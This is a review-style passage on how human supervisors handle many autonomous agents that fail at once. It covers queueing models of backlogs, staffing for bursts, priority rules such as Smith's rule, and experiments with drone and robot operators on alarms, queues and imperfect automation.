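
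Saephan and Sadler's evidence points the other way. They timed 1,075 radio calls from an experiment with twelve pilots. Calls averaged 14.6 seconds when pilots had four aircraft and 13.6 seconds when they had twelve, even though pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale with twelve. Calls in another study also became slightly shorter as pilots went from one aircraft to five.

A radio call follows a fixed script, though, and can't get much longer, whereas working out why a drone has stopped can. The timings also leave out the gap between calls, when a pilot turns to another aircraft and works out what it needs. The simulation set that gap to zero, which Saephan and Sadler call unrealistic. If it were three seconds, utilisation with twelve aircraft would rise from 80% to nearly 98%, so a small switching delay could matter more than anything that happens during the call.

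The best evidence on cases that get harder while they wait comes from hospitals. Selen, Adan and colleagues (2015), in *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems*, cite substantial evidence that patients need more care after a delay, particularly once the delay passes a threshold. They show that planners who ignore this will provide too little capacity. Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian (2025), in *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown*, start from the same observation and argue that schedulers should consider it when choosing whom to treat next. A drone hovering on a draining battery is perhaps comparable to a patient whose illness can progress in the waiting room, but a software agent that has paused cleanly probably isn't.

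Some people respond to pressure by speeding up. In *Staffing Service Systems with Load Dependent Service Rate*, Yom-Tov, Dong and Feldman note that workers adjust their pace in response to fatigue and pressure, using a call centre as their example. Faster handling would help clear a backlog if the help stayed as good. Suppose the supervisor of the 40 agents cuts handling time to 45 seconds per request, but one agent in three comes back with the same problem. The supervisor then handles 80 requests an hour but solves only 53, fewer than before.

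*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) gives an example in which an operator has ten decisions to make in 30 seconds, and the value of each decision rises along an S-shaped curve with the time spent on it. Three seconds each is too little to get any of them right. The best policy is to drop six decisions and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which on the paper's curve is worth about three times as much as splitting the time evenly among all ten. The curve is an assumption and real decisions will differ, but the example shows why an overloaded supervisor might do better by ignoring some requests than by hurrying through all of them.

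### Why pauses can raise the number of requests handled

A supervisor's pace might depend on how hard the person has been working recently as well as on the backlog. Delasay, Ingolfsson and Kolfal (2016) include both factors in *Modeling Load and Overwork Effects in Queueing Systems with Adaptive Service Rates*. Savla and Frazzoli focus on recent workload and conclude that an operator with a long queue may get through more of it by taking breaks.

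In their model, the operator has a state $x$ between 0 and 1 that measures how busy they have been lately. It rises while they work and falls while they rest:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{b - x}{\tau}.$$

Here $b$ is 1 during work and 0 during rest, and $\tau$ sets how long the effects of past work last. The time a task takes, $S(x)$, depends on the state when the operator starts it. Savla and Frazzoli take the general shape of this curve from the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old finding in psychology that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then gets worse. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which the curve was U-shaped, so people were slow after doing either a little work or a lot.

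Suppose a task takes one minute for someone who has been busy up to 70% of the time, and that this rises steadily to 2.5 minutes for someone who never stops. If the effects of work last much longer than a single task, $x$ stays close to the person's utilisation. A supervisor who works without a break then handles 24 requests an hour, while one who rests 30% of the time handles 42.

The best policy is a threshold policy, in which the operator starts the next task only if $x$ is below a fixed value. In one cycle, the operator does a task and then rests until $x$ returns to its starting value. Some starting value makes this cycle as short as possible. Savla and Frazzoli prove that no schedule can finish a series of tasks and return to its starting state faster than by repeating the shortest cycle. The threshold policy matches that limit, so it can keep up with the highest rate of requests that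 any schedule can handle.

They proved this for identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals, which is very different from a burst. The advantage over continuous work also disappears if people don't slow down steeply enough near full utilisation. In *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, a later paper, Savla and Frazzoli (2012) found that the maximum rate is higher when tasks vary randomly in size than when they are all the same. They also reported evidence from human operators, which they called preliminary.

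A supervisor would find it hard to rest during an emergency while 16 cars were waiting, and would have to explain that decision to the passengers. The model also doesn't account for some requests being more urgent than others. It may be safer to keep the supervisor from becoming so overworked, for instance by sending requests to a colleague before the supervisor has worked at full capacity for an hour.

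Too little work could also be a problem. Saephan and Sadler cite research in which people controlling several vehicles performed worse when utilisation was below 40%. If that holds here, the group of 29 agents that was safe from the trap is not far above the limit, at 48%.

### Waiting agents that create more requests

A backlog can also grow because waiting agents cause new requests, even if the supervisor works at a constant pace. A robotaxi that stops in a narrow street, for example, may block the next one, which then needs help too. Suppose handling a request always takes one minute, but each waiting agent raises the request rate of those still running by 10%. The calculation is then the same as for a supervisor who slows down by 10% per waiting agent, and a backlog above 10 grows to 20.

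Suppose each waiting agent slows the supervisor by 5% and also raises the other agents' request rate by 5%. Neither effect alone could trap the group in a large backlog, but together they create a tipping point at about seven waiting agents, beyond which the backlog grows to about 31 of the 40. A company that tested its supervisors in one simulation and its traffic in another might therefore pass both tests and still have a fleet that gets stuck with a large backlog.

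Computer services show this feedback clearly because their clients resend a request if they get no answer. In a simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, a server could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Clients gave up after five seconds and tried again, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then lowered it to five. The server did not recover during the remaining half hour if its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did recover if the queue had room for only 35.

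The reason is probably the length of the wait. A request at the back of a queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to reach the server. By then the client has given up and sent another, so the server spends its time answering abandoned requests. With 35 in the queue, the wait is 3.5 seconds and the answer arrives in time. A version of the test on real cloud infrastructure failed in much the same way, though with a larger share of retries.

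Spare capacity did not protect the server, which was only half loaded before the surge. The comparison with supervised agents is limited, because software can merge repeated requests from the same car into one, but a car that blocks another creates a real second problem. How strongly stopped agents block each other depends on the streets and the traffic, and none of these models includes an estimate of it.

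### A larger pool and larger bursts

Larger pools of supervisors are normally more efficient, so doubling the number of agents takes less than double the staff. If an average of $R$ supervisors are busy at any moment, a common rule is to employ about $R + \sqrt{R}$, sometimes with the square root multiplied by a constant. The extra staff cover random variation in the workload, which grows more slowly than the number of agents.

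Daw, Hampshire and Pender show in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* that this economy disappears when the batches get larger. The staff has to grow in direct proportion to the batch size to keep even some requests from waiting. The table applies both rules to agents like those in the example. In the last column, a common cause stops the same share of the fleet as before, 15 in every 40, and no request has to wait.

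| Agents | Supervisors busy on average | Staff for separate requests | Staff to answer the burst at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 400 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 150 |
| 4,000 | 66.7 | 75 | 1,500 |

The staff needed per 40 agents falls by half from the top row to the bottom for separate requests, but stays at 15 for the burst. Those 15 people would be busy about 4% of the time on a normal day, and few companies would pay for that. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* finds that with smaller staffs, requests can wait even when utilisation is low, which makes average utilisation a poor guide for managers.

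Treating a batch of 15 requests every hour as 15 separate requests spread over the hour gives far too few staff, because requests spread out like that would fit into the 20 minutes the supervisor has to spare. Multiplying the staff needed for a single request by 15 gives too many, because members of a pool can help each other between batches.

An early version of the batch-staffing paper used the model to estimate how many remote operators driverless cars would need in American cities. For batches of a given size, Los Angeles needed 1.8 times as many operators as Minneapolis for 2.1 times as many miles driven. So the usual economies of scale were small when more batches arrived, and absent when each batch grew. The estimates assume one minute per task and use cars' records from 2018, so the ratios are more useful than the operator counts.

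The batches in that version were also unusual, because each came from a single car's request for help. A computer would simulate many possible next moments and send each to a different person. The later version argues that the result also covers ordinary bursts, because requests that come within seconds or minutes of each other behave like a single batch when staffing stays fixed for hours. That seems right for a power cut. But the mathematics assumes that handling times do not depend on the backlog, so it leaves out everything that could make a burst worse than its size alone would suggest.

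Pooling supervisors helps a great deal with a local fault but barely helps when one cause affects the whole fleet. For example, ten supervisors might share 400 agents and take a constant one minute per request. If 15 agents in one neighbourhood stop, the whole pool can clear the backlog in about four minutes, whereas one supervisor alone would need 34.

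## Deciding which agent to help first

When 15 agents are waiting for help, the order in which their supervisor helps them matters because it determines how long each one waits, and some can wait more safely than others. A drone hovering on a full battery loses only time, but a car stopped across a tram line holds up everyone behind it. The order has little effect on the total time needed to help all 15, as long as waiting doesn't change the repairs.

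### Three agents and one supervisor

Suppose three agents stop within seconds of each other. Agent A needs 6 minutes of help, B needs 1 and C needs 2. A causes 3 units of harm every minute until it is running again, B causes 1 and C causes 4. The harm could be measured in money, delayed passengers or anything else.

| Rule | Order | Minutes stopped, all agents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C | 22 | 61 |
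| Highest cost per minute of waiting | C, A, B | 19 | 41 |
| Shortest job first | B, C, A | 13 | 40 |
| Highest cost per minute of work | C, B, A | 14 | 38 |

In the first row, A runs again after 6 minutes and costs 18, B after 7 minutes and costs 7, and C after 9 minutes and costs 36. First come, first served does badly because agents that are quick to fix wait behind a long repair. However, it needs no estimates, and Mau and Dolan point out in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* that it keeps the longest single stop as short as possible.

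The last rule divides each agent's cost per minute by the minutes of help it needs, which gives 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. To see why this works, take two agents $i$ and $j$ that are next to each other in the queue, with costs $w_i$ and $w_j$ per minute and repair times $p_i$ and $p_j$. Helping $i$ first makes $j$ wait $p_i$ minutes longer, which costs $w_j p_i$. Helping $j$ first costs $w_i p_j$ instead. So $i$ should go first if

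$$\frac{w_i}{p_i} > \frac{w_j}{p_j}.$$

Researchers call this Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper. Any order that breaks it can be improved by swapping two adjacent agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a study of AI agents whose questions compete for one person's attention, uses a special case in which every answer takes equally long and the agents have no other work to do while they wait. The person should then answer the most important question first.

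The rule tolerates fairly large errors. The three ratios differ by factors of two, so any one of the six numbers could be wrong by almost a factor of two without changing the order.

The rule can also leave an agent waiting forever. If another agent like B asked for help every minute, the supervisor would never get to A, and a passenger inside A might object. By the rule's measure this is still correct, because spending six minutes on A would leave about six agents like B permanently in the queue, together losing 6 a minute, to save the 3 a minute that A loses.

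### Deadlines, blocking and uncertain repairs

Smith's rule assumes that the supervisor knows how long each repair will take, that the loss from each minute of delay stays constant for each agent, and that the agents do not affect each other. Simultaneous failures can make all three assumptions false.

A supervisor has to start on an agent early enough to meet its deadline, but the agent with the nearest deadline doesn't always have to come first. Suppose A is a drone whose battery will run out in 8 minutes. The lowest-cost order, C-B-A, finishes A after 9 minutes, which is too late. If the supervisor starts with A because its deadline is nearest, the best order is A-C-B, which costs 59. But A can wait two minutes, so C-A-B also meets the deadline and costs only 41.

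Helping the agent with the nearest deadline first will meet every deadline if that is possible. When there is too much work, the same rule can fail badly. Suppose A must be running within 5 minutes but needs 6 minutes of work, while B must be running within 6 minutes and C within 7. If the supervisor follows the rule and starts with A, all three are late. If the supervisor gives up on A, B and C are both running within 3 minutes.

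If there are no deadlines but A physically blocks C, as one stopped robotaxi can block another, C cannot move until A does, so the order C-B-A is impossible. The best remaining order is B-A-C, at a cost of 58. This order comes from treating A and C as one job, which takes 8 minutes and ends a cost of 7 a minute. The job's ratio is 0.875, above A's 0.5 but below B's 1, so B goes first. If B cost only 0.8 a minute, A would go first. A computer that scored each agent separately would give A the lowest priority in both cases.

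When repair times are uncertain, it can be better to try a repair briefly and switch if it doesn't work. Suppose C takes 2 minutes half the time and 20 minutes the other half, and the supervisor can't tell which it will be. Its average is 11 minutes, so its ratio falls to 0.36 and Smith's rule puts it last. The resulting order, B-A-C, has a total weighted delay of 94 on average. It is better to fix B, spend two minutes on C, and then fix A, returning to C afterwards if it still isn't working. This reduces the average to 88 if the supervisor can resume C where they left off, or 92 if they have to start again.

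Waiting can also make a repair take longer. If A's repair takes 12 minutes unless the supervisor starts it within two minutes, the total for the order C-B-A is 56, while the total for C-A-B is still 41.

### Shortest job first in simulations

Mau and Dolan simulated a version of shortest job first that also decides when to interrupt a repair. They assumed that an interrupted repair has to start again from the beginning. If a new request takes $a_2$ minutes and arrives $\Delta t$ minutes into a repair that takes $a_1$, switching reduces total downtime if

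$$a_2 + 2\,\Delta t < a_1.$$

For example, if C's two-minute request arrives one minute into A's six-minute repair, the supervisor should drop A and help C, because 2 + 2 is less than 6. If the request arrives more than two minutes into the repair, the supervisor should finish the repair first.

In the simulation, each robot asked for help once at a random moment within 180 units of time. In groups of 17 or more robots, when repairs took about 15 units each and varied little, the new rule cut downtime by about 30% compared with first come, first served. That figure is hard to explain because the repairs are nearly the same length. If 15 such requests arrived together, the best possible order would cut total downtime by less than 4%. Staggered arrivals would raise the saving, but probably not to 30%.

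The saving was about 50% to 54% when the simulation mixed short, medium and long repairs, and simple arithmetic also shows a large effect for such a mix. If 15 robots stop together, and five need 5 minutes of repair, five need 25 and five need 45, doing the shortest jobs first reduces their total downtime by a third compared with a random order. Mau and Dolan's correction for arrival times makes no difference here because the robots all stop at once.

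The rule also let a simulated supervisor with 25 robots finish about 11 repairs in 180 units of time, compared with 6.6 under first come, first served. This count overstates the rule's advantage, because the rule gets through more repairs partly by leaving the long ones until later. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that long repairs may wait a very long time, and suggest weighting the requests if some matter more than others.

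Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, tested the rule on simulated robots surveying an area. The robots covered ground much faster than they did under first come, first served. Mau also found that one person could always manage at least as many robots as the fan-out formula predicts, and often more. Experiments with people, however, have tended to find that the basic formula predicts too many. The simulated supervisor had accurate repair times and followed the list, which may account for much of the difference.

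Ordering jobs by length may help less when the failures share a cause, because they tend to be similar. If a software fault stops 15 cars and each needs a two-minute restart, no job is shorter than another. The supervisor then has to choose by how much harm waiting would do, which depends on where each car stopped and who is inside.

### Helping where a person adds most

The rules so far assume that a waiting agent stays stopped until someone helps it, but some agents can recover without help, only more slowly. If A would recover by itself after 10 minutes, fixing C and B and then leaving A alone would result in a total loss of 41, compared with 38 if the supervisor fixed A last. Helping A would take six minutes of the supervisor's time and reduce the loss by only 3, and another agent could probably use that time better.

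*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, by Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, models this choice as a restless bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain results. The options, in this case robots, keep changing even when nobody chooses them. Each robot travels through a series of waypoints and may get stuck at any of them until an operator helps. An operator can also drive a working robot through a place where it would be likely to fail.

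Finding the best choice means considering every combination of robot states. With seven waypoints, each robot has 15 possible states, so nine robots have about 38 billion combinations. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* avoids this by giving each robot a score, called a Whittle index. If an operator's help carried a penalty, the index would be the penalty at which helping the robot now is exactly as good as leaving it alone. Two operators help the two robots with the highest indices.

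The researchers could calculate the best policy for up to four robots and two operators. In those cases, the index policy's average cost was within 13% of the best policy's, though the gap grew as the number of robots per operator rose. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, the index policy beat every rule they compared it with, and helping stuck robots in random order did worst. The index policy was also much faster. With nine robots and three operators, it took under two millionths of a second to choose, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took 62 seconds.

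These results apply less well to a group that fails together. Once a power cut has stopped all the robots, it is too late to help one before it gets stuck. The method also requires each robot's chances of failure and recovery, which would have to come from past records, and there may be few records of a rare shared failure. It scores each robot separately, so it can't give A extra priority for blocking C.

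In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, agents can find the missing information themselves even after asking for it, so a question at the front of the queue may no longer need an answer. The paper calculates exactly how much two tasks lose by sharing one person, then uses these pairwise losses to set priorities in larger groups. It also describes a 2024 method by Costen and colleagues that lets robots bid for help. The method weighs the immediate benefit against the value of learning how good each operator is.

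Another approach is to prevent some requests. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), a computer decides whether a robot or a person should make each delivery, accounting for the chance that the robot will later need help from the same staff. It simulates how each choice would affect the whole queue, and uses a robot mainly when that would reduce overall lateness. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to judge when asking is worthwhile, based on its own progress and the results of earlier requests. In simulation and in tests with people and real robots, the robot explored more effectively while sending fewer alerts, and its operators had less work. The study leaves to future work the case where several robots compete for one operator.

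### When the computer chooses the next robot

A good order helps only if people can follow it without losing time. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, using people who searched a simulated office building for disaster victims. Robots followed fixed routes through the building and sent back video. The operators mainly had to spot victims and mark them on a map. When a robot failed, the operator also had to drive it by hand to its next waypoint.

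In the first experiment, 30 people each ran six robots in three 15-minute sessions. In one session they had no alarms, in another a list showed the status of every robot, and in the third a queue showed failures in order of arrival, each appearing only after the operator had dealt with the one before. All failures were equally hard to fix, so in theory the order didn't matter, and the researchers predicted that the list and the queue would work equally well.

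People found the same number of victims in all three sessions. But failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds for the operator's attention with the list, 1,120 with the queue and 1,210 with no alarms. The difference between the list and no alarms was statistically significant. After a victim appeared on a robot's camera, operators also took about 16% less time to select that robot with the list than with the queue. Alarms therefore helped, but they helped much less when the queue showed them one at a time.

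The queue had a better chance in the second experiment. Another 30 people ran eight robots with four kinds of failure: a robot stuck on an obstacle, delayed controls, a frozen camera and a missing position on the map. The researchers had timed ten other people on these repairs, so they could build a queue that always showed the shortest job, which they expected to do best.

| | List of all alarms | First-come queue | Shortest-job queue |
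|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False or duplicate marks | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Seconds between selecting robots and marking victims | 389 | 583 | 478 |

The shortest-job queue came between the other two on every measure. Operators repaired about 8% more failures with it than with the first-come queue, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They repaired slightly more still when they could choose for themselves, but they also missed the most victims, perhaps because watching the list and choosing a robot took attention from the video. Once again, the number of victims found did not differ.

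The researchers have interpreted this experiment in two ways, both consistent with the data. Chien, Lewis and Mehrotra (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, stressed that the shortest-job queue was never worst and did not differ significantly from the best on any measure except missed victims. They concluded that a computer can schedule a person's attention effectively. Lewis and colleagues concluded from the same data that the theory had failed, because it predicted that the queue would perform best. A designer who wants steady performance on both tasks might choose the queue, but these results don't support expecting the large savings in Mau and Dolan's simulations.

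### Why the queue did worse than predicted

The distance between robots does not seem to explain the result. The queue might have sent people to robots far from the one they had just helped, so that they had to learn a new part of the building each time. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot an operator selected and the next. The average was 22.7 with the queue and 23.1 with the list in the first experiment, and 43.0 with the shortest-job queue and 42.6 with the list in the second. However, these averages included switches that people made to look for victims, so the comparison could have missed a small effect on repairs.

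Choosing a robot may also prepare a person to help it. An operator who picks a robot from a list has already looked at its problem and may have begun to plan, while one who is given the next robot in a queue still has to find it on the map and work out what is wrong. Operators may also have put off requests from the queue because they conflicted with what they wanted to do. The experiments did not separate these explanations.

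In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) used the same timed maze task as Crandall and Cummings's 2007 study. They built a computer model from an earlier experiment with 16 people and used it to search for the best priorities in each minute of the task. The model predicted that operators with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed these priorities.

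Twelve new people then ran eight robots in three ways: choosing the next robot themselves, choosing with the computer's suggestions highlighted, or pressing "Next" and taking the robot the computer chose. The automatic version had the lowest average score, but the differences were not significant. People took 1.6 seconds longer over each robot when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves, apparently because they had to find out what was going on. When the researchers put the longer times into the model, its predictions matched the results.

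An extra 1.6 seconds per repair would reduce the number of repairs a supervisor can handle by less than 3% if each takes a minute, but by nearly 10% if each takes 15 seconds. Automatic ordering is therefore more likely to be worth the extra time when repairs are long and differ a lot in length or urgency.

A computer upgrade had also made the model's original predictions wrong. It made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one part of the task from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues used this to argue that a system should guide people's attention rather than dictate it, since small changes can make a model's advice wrong without anyone noticing.

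### Imperfect advice

In *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) compared the alarm list with the shortest-job queue when the system was 90% or 50% reliable. The two displays performed equally well. With the more reliable system, people fixed a larger share of the failures and turned to them sooner, but the extra alerts increased their workload. In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) reported that the queue gave stable results at both levels of reliability.

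Unreliable here meant that the system failed to detect some failures. A list and a queue both leave out those failures, so it makes sense that unreliability hurt both equally. But if the system detects every failure and wrongly puts A ahead of C, a supervisor with a list can still see that C is more urgent and help it first, while one whose queue shows only A doesn't know that C is waiting.

A computer seems especially likely to set the wrong priorities when many agents fail together. It may detect that a car has stopped but not that its passenger is ill, or its estimates of repair times may be based on days when the network was working. A phone call or a camera can sometimes give the supervisor the missing information.

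### Ranking requests without hiding them

The case for letting a computer choose is that people take time to find the next agent and often overlook agents that need help, as they did in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. People in the maze experiment also rated their workload lower when the computer chose. Without advice, their choices matched the computer model's ideal priorities only about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for random choices.

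But with highlighted suggestions, people matched the priorities only about 60% of the time, and three quarters of them did not think the recommendations were ideal or important. Eight of the twelve still liked this version best, and several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to robots they might have missed. Eight liked the automatic version least, often because they couldn't choose the robot they wanted.

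Lewis and colleagues found the opposite in their second experiment, where people were more frustrated with the open list than with either queue. This is probably because the queues controlled only the repairs, and people could still select any robot to look for victims, whereas the computer controlled every choice in the maze. People may accept an imposed order more readily for repairs than for the whole job.

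Optional advice has produced better results. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, built an advising program that looks a few steps ahead and suggests one action at a time, which the operator may ignore. In search-and-rescue and warehouse tasks with over 150 operators, using simulated robots and ten real ones, teams performed significantly better with the advice. In the warehouse, looking further ahead gave better results, but technically minded operators followed the simpler advice significantly more often. A slightly worse suggestion could therefore be more useful if operators are more willing to follow it. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, later applied the idea to one operator with several drones.

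These trials show that suggesting which agent to help first can work better than giving no guidance, but not that it works better than setting an order the supervisor must follow. Even so, the safest design on present evidence is probably a ranked list of all waiting agents, with an order the supervisor can override. The list could also show why an agent ranks highly, for example that its battery has eight minutes left or that two other cars are stuck behind it.

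A large burst of failures might change that judgement. Lewis and colleagues' experiments and the maze study used at most eight robots, and no common cause stopped the whole team in any of them. A supervisor can read a list of three failures at a glance but would have to search through a list of forty. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a queue might do better when choosing between requests becomes harder. A compromise would be to show the three or four most urgent requests in detail and keep the rest visible on a map.

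### Leaving an agent in its fallback state

Sometimes the best choice is to postpone fixing an agent or to abandon it. Lewis and colleagues gave their operators a "Dead" button that removed a hopeless robot from the queue, because operators otherwise couldn't have seen the failures queued behind it. In the earlier maze experiment, operators with eight robots could have scored better by leaving a couple of them outside, but only three of the 16 did. Most of the others sent in more robots than they could look after and had to spend the last minute getting them out. People under pressure may need a prompt to give up on an agent, since they seldom seem to think of it themselves.

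Sending an agent to its fallback state can reduce the total cost more than any change in the order of repairs. Suppose A is a car that could pull over if the supervisor guided it for half a minute, and that this would cut its cost from 3 a minute to 0.5. If the supervisor pulls A over, fixes C and B, and then returns to A, the total cost is 19.5, about half that of the best order without this option. Smith's rule puts pulling over first because it takes half a minute and saves 2.5 a minute, which gives it the highest ratio of any job, 5.

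The benefit is even larger if A was blocking C and pulling over clears the way. The cost is again 19.5, compared with 58 for the best order when A has to stay where it is until someone repairs it. The supervisor only needs to know how to get A out of the way, not what is wrong with it.

Leaving an agent stopped may become more harmful over time, however, because batteries run down and passengers cannot wait indefinitely. Pressing the "Dead" button also stopped a robot from reporting, which is acceptable in simulation but would be dangerous if the robot were carrying someone. A supervisor who puts an agent in a fallback state therefore needs a reminder to return to it before that state becomes unsafe.

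Parking agents one by one also takes time. If 15 cars each need half a minute of guidance, the last one stays in traffic for seven and a half minutes. Cars that can pull over without guidance would avoid that wait, and the supervisor could start on repairs immediately.

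## Experiments with operators of several drones

Drone experiments have tested what people do when the work speeds up, the automation makes mistakes or the number of drones changes. Few have made several drones need help at once. The closest is a study of four drones at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times from that study to the fan-out formula.

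### Four drones and changes that came in bunches

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), twelve people had 30 minutes to guide simulated military drones to 19 targets. Nine of them were air force officers or reserve officer trainees, though none had real experience with drones. The drones' initial plan would have met every deadline, but then new targets and danger zones appeared, orders changed, or a drone developed a fault and had to return to base. The calm session had seven such changes, one at a time and about three minutes apart. The busy session had 13, some in groups of two or three within a minute.

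Three people used each of four displays.

| Display | What the computer did | Result in the busy session |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Listed each drone's schedule | Middling score, most strikes on cancelled targets |
| Timeline | Drew the schedules as coloured bars | Middling score |
| Timeline with advice | Also marked periods of likely overload and suggested ways to relieve them | Lowest score, longest waits |
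| Timeline with automatic firing | Also armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds | Highest score, shortest waits |

In the calm session, all four displays produced similar scores. In the busy session, people did worst with the display that predicted overload and suggested how to avoid it, scoring significantly lower than people with automatic firing.

The advice seems to have added to the overload instead of preventing it. It highlighted busy periods well into the future, and people responded by trying to rearrange the whole schedule. They kept asking to postpone strikes, often too late for the request to have much chance, and a postponement at one target usually upset the timing at the next. Meanwhile, other drones waited, mostly in a few large queues late in the session, when several difficult changes needed attention at once.

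Those queues formed because operators spent time planning for later, not because repairs were slow. Once an operator turned to a drone in trouble, the drone lost less time with this display than with the table or the plain timeline. A group can get stuck with a large backlog if its supervisor loses time between requests.

The busy session had more changes, and they were bunched together, so we cannot tell from this study how much harm the bunching did by itself. A cleaner test would compare 13 changes spread evenly, about one every two minutes and 20 seconds, with the same 13 changes in groups. Only one of the seven kinds of change was a broken drone, and most of the others were new orders or new dangers.

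Operators also made more mistakes in the busy session. Sometimes a red message appeared with a warning sound, meaning that a target was now off limits. Operators destroyed such a target once in about 24 chances in the calm session (roughly 4%) and seven times in about 36 chances in the busy one (roughly 19%). People with automatic firing made this mistake more often than people with the plain timeline or the advice, apparently because they left firing to the computer. But only three people used each display, so the counts are too small to show which is safest.

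The table had an unexpected advantage. Its users had to keep comparing the schedule with a clock on another screen, so they developed a regular scan that caught problems quickly. People with the plain timeline or the advice often watched only the timeline. Some flew drones straight through danger zones marked on the map, or tried to fire when the timeline showed a strike was due, even though the drone was at the wrong target.

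### How one drone's trouble reached the others

In the busy session, some operators eventually could no longer keep up. This didn't happen in the calm session, which had enough quiet time for operators to catch up after each change.

Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways overloaded operators reacted. One operator got confused about where to send a drone and left it circling for over seven minutes, so it missed its last three targets. Two of that operator's other drones stayed close to their best routes throughout. Another operator took nearly five minutes to notice a circling drone, then tried to make up the lost time while still running the other three. One of those three sat at a target for several minutes before flying through a danger zone, and the other two each missed a target. Once the operator gave up on the first drone's remaining targets, they controlled the other three much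 better.

The second case is partial degradation on a very small scale. One drone was in trouble, and three healthy ones performed worse because they shared a supervisor with it. Performance recovered once the supervisor had less to do, as the queueing models would predict for a group stuck with a backlog. But two case histories are too few to establish how often this happens, and these operators lost only points when they gave up on a drone.

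### Alarms that are sometimes wrong

When many drones fail together, the system that reports problems may also be unreliable, for instance because the drones have lost their radio links. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) compared two kinds of mistake such a system can make in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. People flew a simulated drone, searched the ground below and watched for faults in the drone's systems. One group had no automatic fault monitor and one had a perfect monitor. Two other groups had monitors that were right 60% of the time, one prone to missing faults and the other to false alarms.

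People spent less time looking at the ground when the monitor missed faults, because they were checking the drone's systems themselves, and they were slower to turn to an alert when the monitor gave false alarms. Dixon and Wickens distinguish the two effects in further experiments with a single drone, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Missed faults reduce reliance, a person's willingness to assume that all is well while the alarm is silent, and false alarms reduce compliance, the willingness to act when it sounds.

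Both effects would cause longer delays in a large group. A supervisor who doesn't trust the monitor to report every failure, and spends five seconds checking each of twenty drones, needs 100 seconds for each round. If false alarms make the supervisor hesitate for five seconds over each alert, the last of 15 failed drones waits an extra 75 seconds. Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cite a review of 20 studies which found that a monitor does more harm than good when its reliability is below about 70%.

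Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a computer should wait for approval before it acts. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews work by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlled up to four drones. They performed best, understood the situation best and trusted the system most when the computer needed their approval. They did worse when it acted unless they vetoed the decision in time. In the MIT study, by contrast, people scored highest when the computer fired unless they vetoed it.

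The pace of work may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a computer proposes a fix for each of 15 stopped drones, and the supervisor needs ten seconds to check each fix. If every fix needs approval, the supervisor needs two and a half minutes to check them all. If the computer applies the fixes without approval after 30 seconds, the supervisor can check only three, and the other twelve take effect unchecked. With a single failure, the choice hardly matters, because the supervisor has time to check the fix either way.

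People may approve a proposal without checking it properly. In another experiment in the review, people began to accept proposals automatically because they were usually correct, which led to more strikes on things that were not targets. The review also describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, but they also had confusing displays and too little training, so more time might not have been enough.

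### Automation that steps in when attention slips

Even a correct alert can make people miss something else. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults supervised a simulated aircraft and a simulated ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They identified targets from the air, answered radio calls, and restarted or rerouted the ground vehicle whenever it stopped. They also had to press a key if a unit moved on the map. They noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were identifying targets, but only 13% when the ground vehicle had stopped and its status bar was flashing.

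Only one vehicle ever signaled for help in this experiment. With fifteen alerts flashing, an operator would probably miss even more, including a sixteenth drone in trouble that had not raised an alarm.

In a second experiment, the computer could take over target identification halfway through the mission. In one condition it never did, in another it always did, and in the adaptive condition it did only if the person had noticed fewer than two of the first four moves on the map. The table shows the results for the second half of the mission.

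| | No help | Fixed help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
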